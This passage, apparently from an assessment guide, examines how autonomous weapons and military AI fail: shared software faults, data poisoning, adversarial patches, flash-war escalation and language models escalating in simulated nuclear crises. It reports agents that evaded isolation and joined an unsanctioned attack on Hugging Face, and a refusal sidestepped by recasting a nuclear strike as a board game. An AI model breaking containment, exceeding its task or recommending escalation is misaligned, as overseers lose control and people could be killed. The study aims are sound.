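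As Scharre points out, anyone could have foreseen that a fighter would cross the date line, yet the tests did not reveal what the software would do there. A thousand more hours over the United States, on the same side of the line, would have made the F-22's record look better but left the fault in place. Engineers found the cause within hours of the failed flight, and a senior officer said no further testing was planned. An assessor would have wanted to know which other ordinary conditions had not been tested.

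### Looking for what the units share

An assessor can start by listing what the units have in common, because the number that fail depends on it. The list should include things outside the weapon, which the maker may not regard as part of the product.

| What the units share | How one fault reaches many units | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Every copy contains the same mistake | Components that supposedly separate systems have in common |
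| Training data | Models trained on the same images may confuse the same objects | Where the data came from, and whether different models fail on the same images |
| Updates | One bad release goes to the whole fleet | Who can approve a release, and how fast a unit can return to the old version |
| Navigation signals | A false or missing signal misleads every receiver in range | A trial of the whole group without satellite navigation |
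| Communications | One outage cuts off every unit | What each unit does when the link drops |
| Enemy tactics | A trick that fools one copy should fool the others | Red-team results against the group as well as a single unit |

Two trials of US Navy drone boats in 2025 show why the list needs both software and communications. In May the Navy tried to launch 30 boats, but they rejected their inputs and went idle. Crews towed boats to shore until nine the next morning. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes *The Wall Street Journal*'s story. The boats relied on Lattice, autonomy software from Anduril, so an assessor would look there first, though sharing software does not prove that it caused the failure. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

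The cause in August was clearer. A worldwide outage of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, left two dozen boats drifting off California for almost an hour. Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon's Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters report based partly on internal Navy documents, describes the incident. A reliability test of a single boat would not have revealed this risk. In April, the volume of data had already strained the connection when the Navy ran several boats and flying drones at once, so the size of the group was part of the cause.

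### Mass fratricide

The F-22s and the boats stopped performing their tasks. Scharre worries more about mass fratricide, in which a fleet keeps operating but attacks its own side. A weapon that fires without human approval can repeat a mistake until it runs out of ammunition. If the conditions that caused the mistake also affect other copies of the weapon, many of them will attack friendly forces before anyone understands the problem.

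Armed machines that ignore orders could do harm without firing, because troops would have to stay out of any area full of them, much as they stay out of a minefield. Scharre credits John Borrie, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute, with comparing such weapons to a mad guard dog that no longer responds to commands.

In Scharre's comparison, soldiers are safer as a group because their mistakes differ. In the same confusing situation, some will fire while others hesitate or call headquarters, which gives somebody time to stop the rest. In the formula, β is therefore low for human error, even where p is high.

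The β for human operators is not zero, however, because soldiers share training, doctrine and intelligence reports. In 2003, Patriot crews at different sites, taught to trust the same software, shot down two friendly aircraft within about ten days. If a thousand operators approve whatever the software recommends, their β is roughly that of the software. Human approval makes failures less alike only to the extent that operators have their own information and feel free to act on it. Scharre's comparison is therefore considerably weaker for operators who see only an icon than for people who can see the target themselves.

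He deduces this risk from the way software is copied. The F-22 case supports his claim that one flaw can affect many aircraft, but those aircraft lost their navigation and did not attack anyone. Mass fratricide also requires that many weapons have friendly forces within reach and encounter the trigger at about the same time. These conditions make it less likely than a fleet that stops working, but an enemy would try to create them.

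### An enemy who exploits a shared weakness

An attacker has to fool many soldiers to defeat a thousand of them by deception, but a single weakness may be enough to defeat a thousand copies of one program, and the attacker might find it by studying one captured drone. A β taken from peacetime records is a poor guide to such attacks, because those records count accidents, while an attacker tries to make many systems fail together at a bad time.

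The weakness can be in the signals the units receive. A false navigation signal gives a wrong position to every receiver that accepts it. If drones then compare their positions, the results will agree and will seem to confirm the false reading.

The shared weakness can also be in software updates. An intruder who corrupts an update before its release can use the fleet's own distribution system to send it to every unit. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* explains why this is worse for autonomous weapons. An intruder might ground a fighter but would struggle to fly it with a pilot in the cockpit. To use a remotely piloted drone, the intruder would have to reproduce its controls. With an autonomous weapon, the intruder needs only to alter the instructions, because the weapon carries them out by itself. A remote "kill switch" might stop it, but only if the radio link works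 and the software still responds to the command.

Misleading images are another route to such failures. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, printed patterns designed to hide cars from software that detects vehicles in aerial images. Outdoors, the patterns lowered the software's confidence that a car was there. But the arrangement that worked best in computer simulation did not work best outdoors, so an assessor who relies on simulated attacks may prepare for the wrong one. The experiment used one civilian detector, and the researchers knew exactly how it worked, which an enemy might not.

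An attacker can also tamper with the data from which the software learns. In *AutoDetect*, a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) trained software to recognise civilian cars, military trucks and tanks, after altering some of the training images so that a particular pattern would later cause mistakes. When they altered 20 per cent of the images, the attack succeeded at most 10 per cent of the time. When they altered 40 per cent, it succeeded up to 52 per cent of the time, but the software's accuracy score on normal images fell from 94 to about 72, which a competent tester would probably have noticed. The researchers could not be sure how many of the errors came from the pattern, because the software made similar errors on clean pictures.

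These results are only a first indication because they come from just 1,456 images, but they suggest that this kind of tampering is harder than one might fear. The study's warning about supply is more worrying. Military developers increasingly start from public image collections and models trained by others, because building everything themselves is slow and sometimes impossible. Two rival companies could therefore sell an army different drones built from the same corrupted images or models.

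All of this assumes that the machines fail without influencing each other. An incident outside the military in July 2026 suggests that AI agents can also draw one another into misbehavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry for the evaluation group METR, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a test of hacking skill had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. Some acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. These agents were not controlling weapons, and many had a shared reason to look for a way around the test, because the testers had unintentionally given them impossible tasks.

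### What diversity and staggered updates can achieve

To guard against shared failures, a force can run different software on different units, release each update to a small group first, and keep separate update systems so that one intruder cannot reach every unit.

In the earlier drone example, the whole fleet runs one version of the software, and a shared fault disables it on 1 mission in 1,000. If half of the fleet ran a second version that was just as reliable and had entirely separate faults, the chance of losing both halves on the same mission would drop to 1 in a million. But the chance of losing at least one half would double to about 2 in 1,000, because either version could fail. Using two versions therefore helps a force that can fight with half its drones, but makes failure more likely for one that can't.

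The calculation also depends on the two versions having separate faults. If a tenth of the faults affect both, for instance because the versions share training data, the chance of losing everything is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher than calculated. An enemy will look for such common faults. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of how to defend aerial vehicle detectors, describes attackers who do not know the defences and try to make one pattern that works against any model. It treats this as the most practical kind of attack. Two detectors from different makers may therefore share more weaknesses than the procurement office assumes.

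Designers sometimes build diversity into a single weapon by having three different programs vote on what a target is. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) describes the limits of this approach for AI agents. A shared failure defeats all three programs at once. Adding more programs also doesn't prevent failures in whatever counts the votes. The system can refer disagreements to a person, but this doesn't catch cases where all three programs agree on the same wrong answer. The person also makes mistakes, and any calculation of the system's reliability has to include them.

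Staged release works well against faults that appear soon after an update, but it does little about a weakness an enemy is saving for later or a condition the first group never encounters. The F-22 squadron might have learned more from staging the journey, since a pair of jets sent ahead across the Pacific with a tanker would probably have found the fault.

These measures have drawbacks, which an assessor should expect the developer to raise. Two versions of the software need twice the testing, or each gets half as much. Crews must learn the differences, and boats running different versions must be able to identify each other as friendly. A backup for Starlink means paying for a second network that may be worse. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that Starlink's benefits outweigh the risk of an outage. That seems reasonable if an outage delays a test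 by an hour, but less so if it disables boats that a battle depends on.

Delaying a fix also carries risk. The Patriot battery at Dhahran was waiting for a patch that already existed. Common software can be repaired quickly, and *Time* reported that a single patch fixed the F-22 problem within 48 hours. If a force releases a security fix in stages, the last units to receive it stay vulnerable for longer, and an enemy who obtains the new version can compare it with the old one to find the weakness. A release plan therefore needs a fast route for urgent fixes, but that route can also send a bad update to every unit at once.

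## Failures that could start or widen a war

A war could start even if every machine on both sides does what its designers intended. Two automated forces might react to each other until they are fighting. Software might also give leaders a false warning or bad advice that they act on.

### How two automated forces could drift into a fight

A flash war is fighting that automated systems begin or widen by reacting to each other faster than people can intervene. There is no well-documented example, so the concern rests on reasoning.

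Suppose two hostile navies patrol the same strait with armed drones. Each fears it would lose the first minutes of a battle waiting for human approval, so it lets its drones respond to certain acts on their own. The rules for these responses are secret, so each navy has tested its drones against a guess at the other's rules. Then a drone from the first navy strays too close to the second navy's drones, and they jam it. The first navy's rules treat jamming as the start of an attack and permit a shot. The second navy's rules permit several shots in return. By the time the commanders understand what is happening, both navies have lost drones, and each has logs it can cite as evidence that it was only responding to the other.

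A small calculation shows why neither navy could have found this in its own tests. Suppose side A answers each hostile act with 0.9 times the force it met, and side B with 1.3 times. One full round then multiplies the violence by

0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17.

If a round takes ten seconds, 30 rounds fit into five minutes, and 1.17³⁰ is about 111. The numbers are made up, and real forces run out of ammunition. But whether a fight grows depends on the product of both sides' factors, and A's engineers know only their own, 0.9. They would wrongly conclude that their drones calm every fight they enter.

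A can still reduce the violence on its own by cutting its response to 0.7. The product then falls to 0.91, and after 30 rounds only about 6 per cent of the original violence is left. However, A's drones would also respond less forcefully to a real attack.

### The flash crash of 2010

A flash war is usually compared to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell nearly 10 per cent within minutes. American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traced the crash to one firm's program for selling about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures, contracts whose price follows the market as a whole.

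The program sold in proportion to how much everyone else was trading, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume of trading, so the program sold faster. Scharre notes that the sale took 20 minutes, when it would normally have taken several hours.

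At about 2.45 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused trading in those futures for five seconds. Buyers came back and the price began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling for several minutes, a few to one cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

Researchers disagree about how much the selling program contributed to the crash. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and an official at one of the regulators called his conduct "at least significantly responsible" for the imbalance that helped cause the crash. If that is right, he was exploiting the predictable behaviour of other people's algorithms. An armed group that wanted two powers to fight could try to exploit their drones in the same way.

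The analogy fails because war has no equivalent of the trading halt that ended the crash. Regulators have since extended these "circuit breakers", which stop every trader at once, so widely that more than 1,000 tripped on a single day in August 2015. In war, Scharre writes, there is no arbiter to call "time out". A navy that pauses alone can't quickly check whether the enemy has paused too. If it hasn't, the navy may lose ships, and those losses, unlike trades, can't be cancelled afterwards.

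Other differences make runaway escalation seem less likely in war than in the stock market. Missiles take minutes to arrive and ships take hours, which gives people some time to intervene, and most governments want to avoid a war far more than a trader wants to avoid a bad sale. The analogy is therefore closest for jamming, cyberattacks and air defence, where an exchange might last seconds, and fairly weak for a ground invasion. But trading algorithms interact every day, so their makers can learn from small crashes, whereas rival military systems might first interact at full speed during a crisis.

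### RAND's wargame on thinking machines

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) reports a wargame about a future crisis in East Asia. It was written by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the military. The game involved the United States, China, Japan and the two Koreas, whose forces made wide use of AI and autonomous systems. Human players made the decisions, including how much freedom to give the machines.

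The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The players also used the autonomy settings as signals, switching forces to a more automatic mode to show resolve. Such a signal may frighten an opponent, but it works only by making war harder to avoid. The flash-war argument is usually based on the assumption that states automate to be fast, and the game suggests that they might also do it to look committed.

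RAND also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. A government shows that it is prepared to risk lives when it sends a ship with 300 sailors aboard, but not when it sends a drone.

The game is limited evidence because it was a single exploratory exercise in which the machines behaved as people imagined future machines would. It shows that experienced players can get into this kind of trouble, and how these players did, but an advisory study would be misreading it to cite it for how likely such trouble is.

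### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

Failures could also start a war by misleading the people who decide whether to fight. On 9 November 1979, screens at the headquarters of North American air defence and at other American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data from a simulated attack had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would direct a nuclear war, without the president aboard. Duty officers checked the satellites and radars that would have detected real missiles, found nothing, and declared a false alarm within minutes.

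On 26 September 1983 a Soviet system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Scharre recounts that doctrine required the officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, to report the attack to higher headquarters. Petrov thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense, and he suspected the new computer system, so he reported a malfunction instead. He was right. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds.

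Nobody knows what Soviet leaders would have done with a different report. They would have had minutes to decide, at a very tense time. They could have telephoned Washington, but, as Scharre points out, they would have learned nothing from a denial, since a country that had just launched a surprise attack would deny it too.

Different safeguards worked in these two cases, though both are often told as stories of human judgement saving the world from a computer. Petrov doubted the warning because the reported attack was so small. That reasoning would have been useless in 1979, when the data came from a simulation of a full-scale attack and presumably looked like one. In 1979, a second set of sensors that did not depend on the faulty data helped expose the error. An independent check like this can catch a false alarm even when the officer on duty does not, so a warning system without one depends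 on that officer's judgement.

A program in Petrov's place would have followed its designers' instructions, which under Soviet doctrine would have meant passing on the alarm.

### Language models in simulated crises

Governments now have large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which can summarise intelligence and suggest a response rather than only raise an alarm. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, set the threshold for a global catastrophe at a million deaths. They doubt that autonomous weapons will reach it soon, given the weapons' cost and the number states can produce. They are much more worried about AI in and around nuclear forces.

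Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. An AI model could still influence such a decision through the options it lists, particularly if tired staff are prone to automation bias. Researchers have therefore put language models in simulated crises to test what they recommend.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an early and much-cited experiment. A later replication, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), describes the design. In each run, a single model played eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days. The nations chose from 27 actions, scored from −2 for steps such as peace negotiations to 60 for nuclear escalation. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues ran each combination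 of five models and three opening situations ten times. Every model escalated at first, and none had de-escalated by the end. The researchers found no predictable pattern in the jumps in escalation. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained on human ratings of its answers, performed worst.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a larger experiment with newer models. Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two opposing nuclear-armed states in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time, so each had to guess what the other would do. Each first announced an intention, which could be a lie, and then chose one of 30 actions ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally an "accident" raised a nuclear-level action by one to three steps, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

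Payne reports that models used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for a battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games, and that 76 per cent of the games reached threats of a strategic nuclear attack. A side reached all-out nuclear war three times, apparently in only two of the games. No model ever picked any of the eight options that conceded something. Nuclear threats rarely deterred the opponent, which moved to a lower level only a quarter of the time after a nuclear-level action.

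GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. In games without one, it was so restrained that it lost all four of its games against the other two models. With a deadline, it won six of eight, and its median peak escalation level rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that ends at 1,000. A tester who had seen only the open-ended games would have called it the safest of the three. Payne concedes that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the change.

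### Reading Payne's numbers

The rules of this game matter when applying the 95 per cent figure to a real system. Each turn, territory moved towards the side that had escalated more, in proportion to the gap, and a side that gained enough territory won outright. Nuclear fighting wore down both armies, but winning did not depend on how many civilians survived. The models received the territorial balance and the results of earlier turns, so the experiment partly measured whether they could work out that escalating was a good way to win.

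The paper also seems to overcount nuclear use. It counts everything from 450 upwards on the scale as use of tactical weapons, but this includes a "strategic nuclear threat" at 850 and a "final nuclear warning" at 950, neither of which necessarily involves firing a weapon. A side that went straight from conventional fighting to the threat would apparently count as having used one. The true share of games with nuclear use may therefore be lower, though probably still high.

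The paper is also inconsistent about the worst outcomes. According to the main text, GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war (1,000), but accidents twice escalated its actions to that level, from 725 and from 950. Some footnotes say that it chose 1,000, but the main text is more detailed and more believable. If the main text is correct, only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. In one of the two accidents, GPT-5.2 had described its strikes as "controlled", which is a reason to be wary of how a model labels its own plan.

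No one seems to have repeated Payne's experiment independently. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study, but it contrasts with Payne's. International relations experts wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Eight models then gave about 380,000 answers in total to multiple-choice questions about what a state should do. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers on escalation, but the models recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model.

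Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, got nearly the opposite result with a single move. The model advises a nuclear-armed country whose leaders expect it to win, against an opponent that has no nuclear weapons and can't retaliate. Launching guarantees victory. Several models refused when asked about a strike directly, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic board game.

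GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments, which makes it possible to compare the set-ups with the model held constant.

| Set-up | How often GPT-5.2 went nuclear |
|---|---|
| Touchent: one move, launching wins without risk | 93 to 100 per cent of runs |
| Payne: games with a deadline | All games, at 450 or above on his scale |
| Payne: games without a deadline | 17 per cent of games, by the same measure |
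| Jensen and colleagues: one question, five options | Under 2 per cent of answers |

Part of the gap comes from the units, because a game has many turns and each is a chance to use a nuclear weapon. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a side that used one on 2 per cent of its turns, independently each time, would do so in about 27 per cent of such games. The units can't explain the rest of the gap. The behaviour depends heavily on what the researchers told the model, what it could gain and how much time it had, so a rate of nuclear use for GPT-5.2 tells us little unless the situation is specified.

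### Small changes that shift the advice

The advice also varies when the same question is repeated, which a commander who asks only once would not see. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the options. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. For DeepSeek's model, the figure was 42 per cent.

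A model's advice can be consistent without being restrained. Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use more often than any other model in the study.

The models' answers also varied with the country they were advising. Averaged across models, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, because states have different nuclear doctrines. When the models advised China, a quarter of the explanations the researchers reviewed mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

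Touchent found that language can also affect whether a model launches. In a scenario where its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. He then kept the English prompt and told the model which language to reason in. It launched in 93 per cent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese. The 93 per cent is perhaps more troubling, since telling the model to write out its analysis in English apparently more than doubled the launch rate from the original 40 per cent. Each figure comes from only 30 runs, and five of his nine models launched nearly always in any language, or at least no less often in Japanese.

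Elbaum and Panter see such sensitivity as good news. They reran the neutral scenario of the 2024 experiment with a small model from the French company Mistral, which they chose because it had little safety training. Making the model's output less random cut its average escalation score by 48 per cent. Telling it to think about ways to de-escalate before acting cut the score by 57 per cent, from 6.37 to 2.76. The model took roughly six nuclear actions in ten simulations with the original settings and none with the de-escalation prompt. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

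The results support a narrower conclusion. The test used one small model, and escalation rose over the 14 days even with the better prompt. The score also does not measure whether a nation achieved its aims, so a nation that gave everything away would score very well. If fewer than 50 words can halve escalation, a hurried officer who writes a different prompt might double it. Somebody therefore has to test the prompt as part of the system and protect it from casual editing.

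### Comparing the models with people

High escalation rates mean little without a human comparison. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested people on the same games or questions. Other researchers have tested people and models on the same crises, but those crises involved no nuclear decisions.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a two-move wargame about a conflict between the United States and China. Models and experts agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. How aggressive the models were depended on which model was used and on whether it simulated a discussion among the players or only stated what a team would do. Payne's summary, that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, is therefore less qualified than the study's own finding. The simulated discussions contained little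 real interaction between players, and the models could not reproduce the effect of a player's background.

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and options that groups of American students had received in four crisis simulations. The models picked the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. All the models chose more severe actions from one round to the next, but the students did too, so escalation alone does not distinguish the models from the students.

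Agreement with a group of students is a strange target, because nobody claims that the students were right, and two groups in the same role might not have agreed with each other more than half the time. It is more useful to know that the models justified their choices mainly in terms of cooperation and stability, even as the choices became more severe. A reviewer who read only the explanations would be too reassured.

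These experiments can find weaknesses in models. They can show, for example, whether a model becomes far more aggressive when it has a deadline, which is worth knowing before anyone builds a crisis tool on it. They can't be used to estimate the chance that a deployed system will start a war, because a real tool has its own instructions, documents and users, and its advice goes to people who can ignore it. The games also don't show how presidents or generals would behave. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), another study of this kind, gives the same caution about its own results, and it applies to most of the other studies.

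### The case that AI could make war less likely

Leaders have blundered into crises without computers, when they were tired, frightened and badly informed and had minutes to decide. Software that compares satellite, radar and radio data could catch a false alarm sooner than a duty officer can. A model that drafts options quickly might leave a president more time to consider them. Elbaum and Panter give the example of a staff officer who feeds in reports of Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. Planners could also rehearse a crisis thousands of times and find out which of their plans would look like an attack to the other side.

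Uncrewed forces might also help prevent escalation. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The lack of a crew, which made drones a weak deterrent in RAND's game, made this loss easier to accept.

This argument is serious, and it is strongest on warning. An independent source of information ended the 1979 alarm, and another such source would be welcome almost anywhere. But the software has to be truly independent, because if it draws on the same satellite as the alarm, it will confirm the alarm, which is the common-cause failure again. Better information about an enemy's forces can also be dangerous, because a state that thinks its rival can find all its missile launchers has a reason to fire them early.

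The argument about time is weaker, because leaders may use the saved minutes to act before their opponent does rather than to think. The opponent, seeing this, may hurry too. Elbaum and Panter themselves acknowledge that speed and lack of emotion can be drawbacks in a crisis, when leaders may need to slow down and imagine the other side's position. Payne suggests that fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and a language model presumably doesn't feel fear.

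So far the evidence that AI calms crises is no better than the evidence that it inflames them. "Slower, advisory use" seems less dangerous than automatic response, because a bad recommendation does harm only if someone acts on it. A developer who relies on this argument should be able to show that the use really is slow, for instance with a minimum delay between a recommendation and an order, and that staff can consult other sources in that time.

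### What to ask about pace, signals and stopping

To assess a weapon that can respond by itself, an assessor can start by measuring how long the system takes to respond to a hostile act and how long a commander takes to notice a problem, decide to stop the system and get that order to every unit with the radio links jammed. If the system takes 20 seconds and the commander takes four minutes, the system can respond about 12 times before anyone stops it. The assessor can then consider what 12 responses could do, and whether capping their number or strength would make the result tolerable.

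Testing a system against a copy of itself reveals little about how it would interact with a foreign one. A red team should build automated opponents with rules that the developer has not seen, including some that make them overreact. Testers can then check whether exchanges escalate, and adjust the system's responses until exchanges die down with most of the opponents. If they can't achieve this, the system probably shouldn't respond automatically near a rival's forces in peacetime.

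Assessors should test separately whether the system can read signals, such as whether it can tell a warning shot from an attack, or a ship that is withdrawing from one that is manoeuvring to fire. In Payne's games, a side that escalated by accident knew it was an accident but its opponent didn't, which is realistic. Assessors should also find out who would tell the other government about an accident, over what channel, and what evidence they could offer without giving away secrets. Commanders may also be tempted to use the automatic mode as a threat. Payne cites an experiment by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) which suggests that nuclear threats backed by automation can be more credible because people have less control over them. If a war plan relies on that effect, the safety case cannot assume that commanders will always switch to manual in a crisis.

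Assessors should present a decision-support system with the same crisis many times, with the options in a different order, with and without a deadline, and in each language its users work in. They can then measure how often its recommendation changes from peaceful to military action, or from conventional to nuclear action, when the facts are the same. It also helps to have experienced officers answer the same questions independently, so that assessors can compare the variation in the system's answers with the variation among the officers.

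Testers should examine the options a model is given as closely as the choice it makes. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options in a small sample, the models did so in 12 of 64 answers on escalation. Across all topics, the alternatives they proposed were mostly combinations or conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. A tool that offers only ranked degrees of force cannot recommend talks, so testers should add concessions, delays and requests for more information to the list. In Payne's games, models could make concessions but never did, so testers should also check whether the tool can recommend backing down in a crisis where that is plainly the right answer.

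## Estimating how likely a rare failure is

After listing the ways a weapon could fail, an assessor has to estimate how likely each one is. Testers can count common failures in trials, but failures that could kill hundreds of people or start a war are usually too rare to measure this way. A weapon that has never failed in trials may just not have been tested enough for a rare failure to appear.

### The rule of three

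Suppose a weapon fails in a certain way with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is large, a long clean run would take remarkable luck. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would produce a clean run less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value they keep is the 95 per cent upper bound, which solves

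(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n.

The rule of three lets an assessor claim, after 3,000 trials without a failure, with 95 per cent confidence that the weapon fails on fewer than about 1 trial in 1,000.

| Claim (95 per cent confidence) | Clean trials needed | Time at ten trials a day |
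|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 months |
| Fewer than 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 82 years |
| Fewer than 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 820 years |

These numbers hold only if no trial fails. With one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so supporting a claim of 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000.

The bound is only an upper limit and shouldn't be read as an estimate of the failure rate, which could be far lower or even zero. Reporting "no failures in 300 trials" as a failure rate of zero is also a mistake, because a weapon that fails on average once in 100 trials would get through 300 trials without a failure about one time in twenty.

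### Two papers from 1993

Two papers from 1993 applied this kind of arithmetic to life-critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that fails on one ten-hour mission in a billion. Testers running a single copy would wait about 1.1 million years, on average, to see a failure. If they ran 10,000 copies at once, they would still wait 114 years.

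Developers can fix each bug they find and extrapolate the improvement, but reaching the target can still take far too long. Butler and Finelli tried this extrapolation with data from six programs. In one, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

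*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes similar diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to first find the faults that show up often, so the remaining ones rarely show up. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. If a fleet of 1,000 drones had such faults and ran constantly, each fault would cause an error somewhere in the fleet about every five years.

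Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what a clean run implies about the future. For an observer with no prior knowledge of a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is one half, and the chance of another 10,000 is 1 in 11. An observer can be more confident if there are good reasons to trust the design, but the test doesn't supply that extra confidence. Anyone who concludes after a 1,000-hour test that the system will probably run for a million hours must have more or less believed that before the test.

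Both papers are mostly about targets stricter than many weapons need. Ashmore (2014), writing from a British defence laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Military systems often have looser safety requirements than similar civil ones. Littlewood and Strigini explain that protection from the enemy depends on sophisticated technology, while protection from accidents favours simple, conservative designs. Testers can check a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 within a year. That limit may be acceptable for a drone that sometimes crashes into the sea, but few people would accept it for a failure that could start a war.

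### From a rate to a number of incidents

A probability of 1 in 100,000 is hard to judge without knowing how often the weapon will have a chance to fail. Each such chance is an exposure, for example a mission or an hour of flight. The expected number of incidents is

probability of failure per exposure × number of exposures.

Exposures can grow quickly, as with the US Navy's drone boats. A Navy official expected the fleet of medium-sized vessels to grow from about four to more than 30 by 2030, alongside thousands of smaller boats and aircraft (Military Times, *US Army tests autonomous boats during Philippine exercise*, 2026). The Navy ordered 30 medium vessels in September 2026 (Trevithick, *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships To Finally Advance Its 'Medium' Uncrewed Vessel*, 2026).

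Suppose a navy has 2,000 small armed boats that each make 100 missions a year, or 200,000 in total. If a boat attacks the wrong vessel on 1 mission in 100,000, the navy should expect two such attacks a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − e⁻², or 86 per cent. But 3,000 trials without a wrong attack would rule out only rates above 1 in 1,000, which is 200 wrong attacks a year. Lowering that limit to two a year would take 300,000 such trials, more than the number of missions the whole fleet makes in a year.

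Failure rates should be measured in units that reflect when the risk occurs. Littlewood and Strigini suggest measuring flight-control failures per flight rather than per hour, because most of the risk comes at take-off and landing. For the boats, most of the risk comes when they meet friendly or civilian vessels, so a thousand hours on an empty sea would add almost nothing to the evidence.

### False alarms when threats are rare

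A weapon that classifies what it sees has far more chances to mistake a harmless object for a threat than to miss a real threat, because most of the objects around it are harmless. The Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003 faced this imbalance. The Defense Science Board's task force counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements of enemy missiles in 30 days. It gave the ratio as 4,000 to 1, though its counts work out to about 4,560 to 1.

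Suppose a classifier correctly labels 99 per cent of missiles and classifies the aircraft on each sortie once. The table shows how many of its missile alarms would be real.

| Aircraft it labels as missiles | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 2 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 18 per cent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 9 | 68 per cent |

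The classifier in the top row correctly identifies 99 per cent of aircraft and 99 per cent of missiles, yet 98 per cent of its alarms are false because it encounters far more aircraft than missiles. In a test with equal numbers of each, 99 per cent of its alarms would be real. An assessor should therefore ask for the error rate on harmless objects separately, and multiply it by the number of harmless objects the weapon will encounter in service to estimate the number of false alarms.

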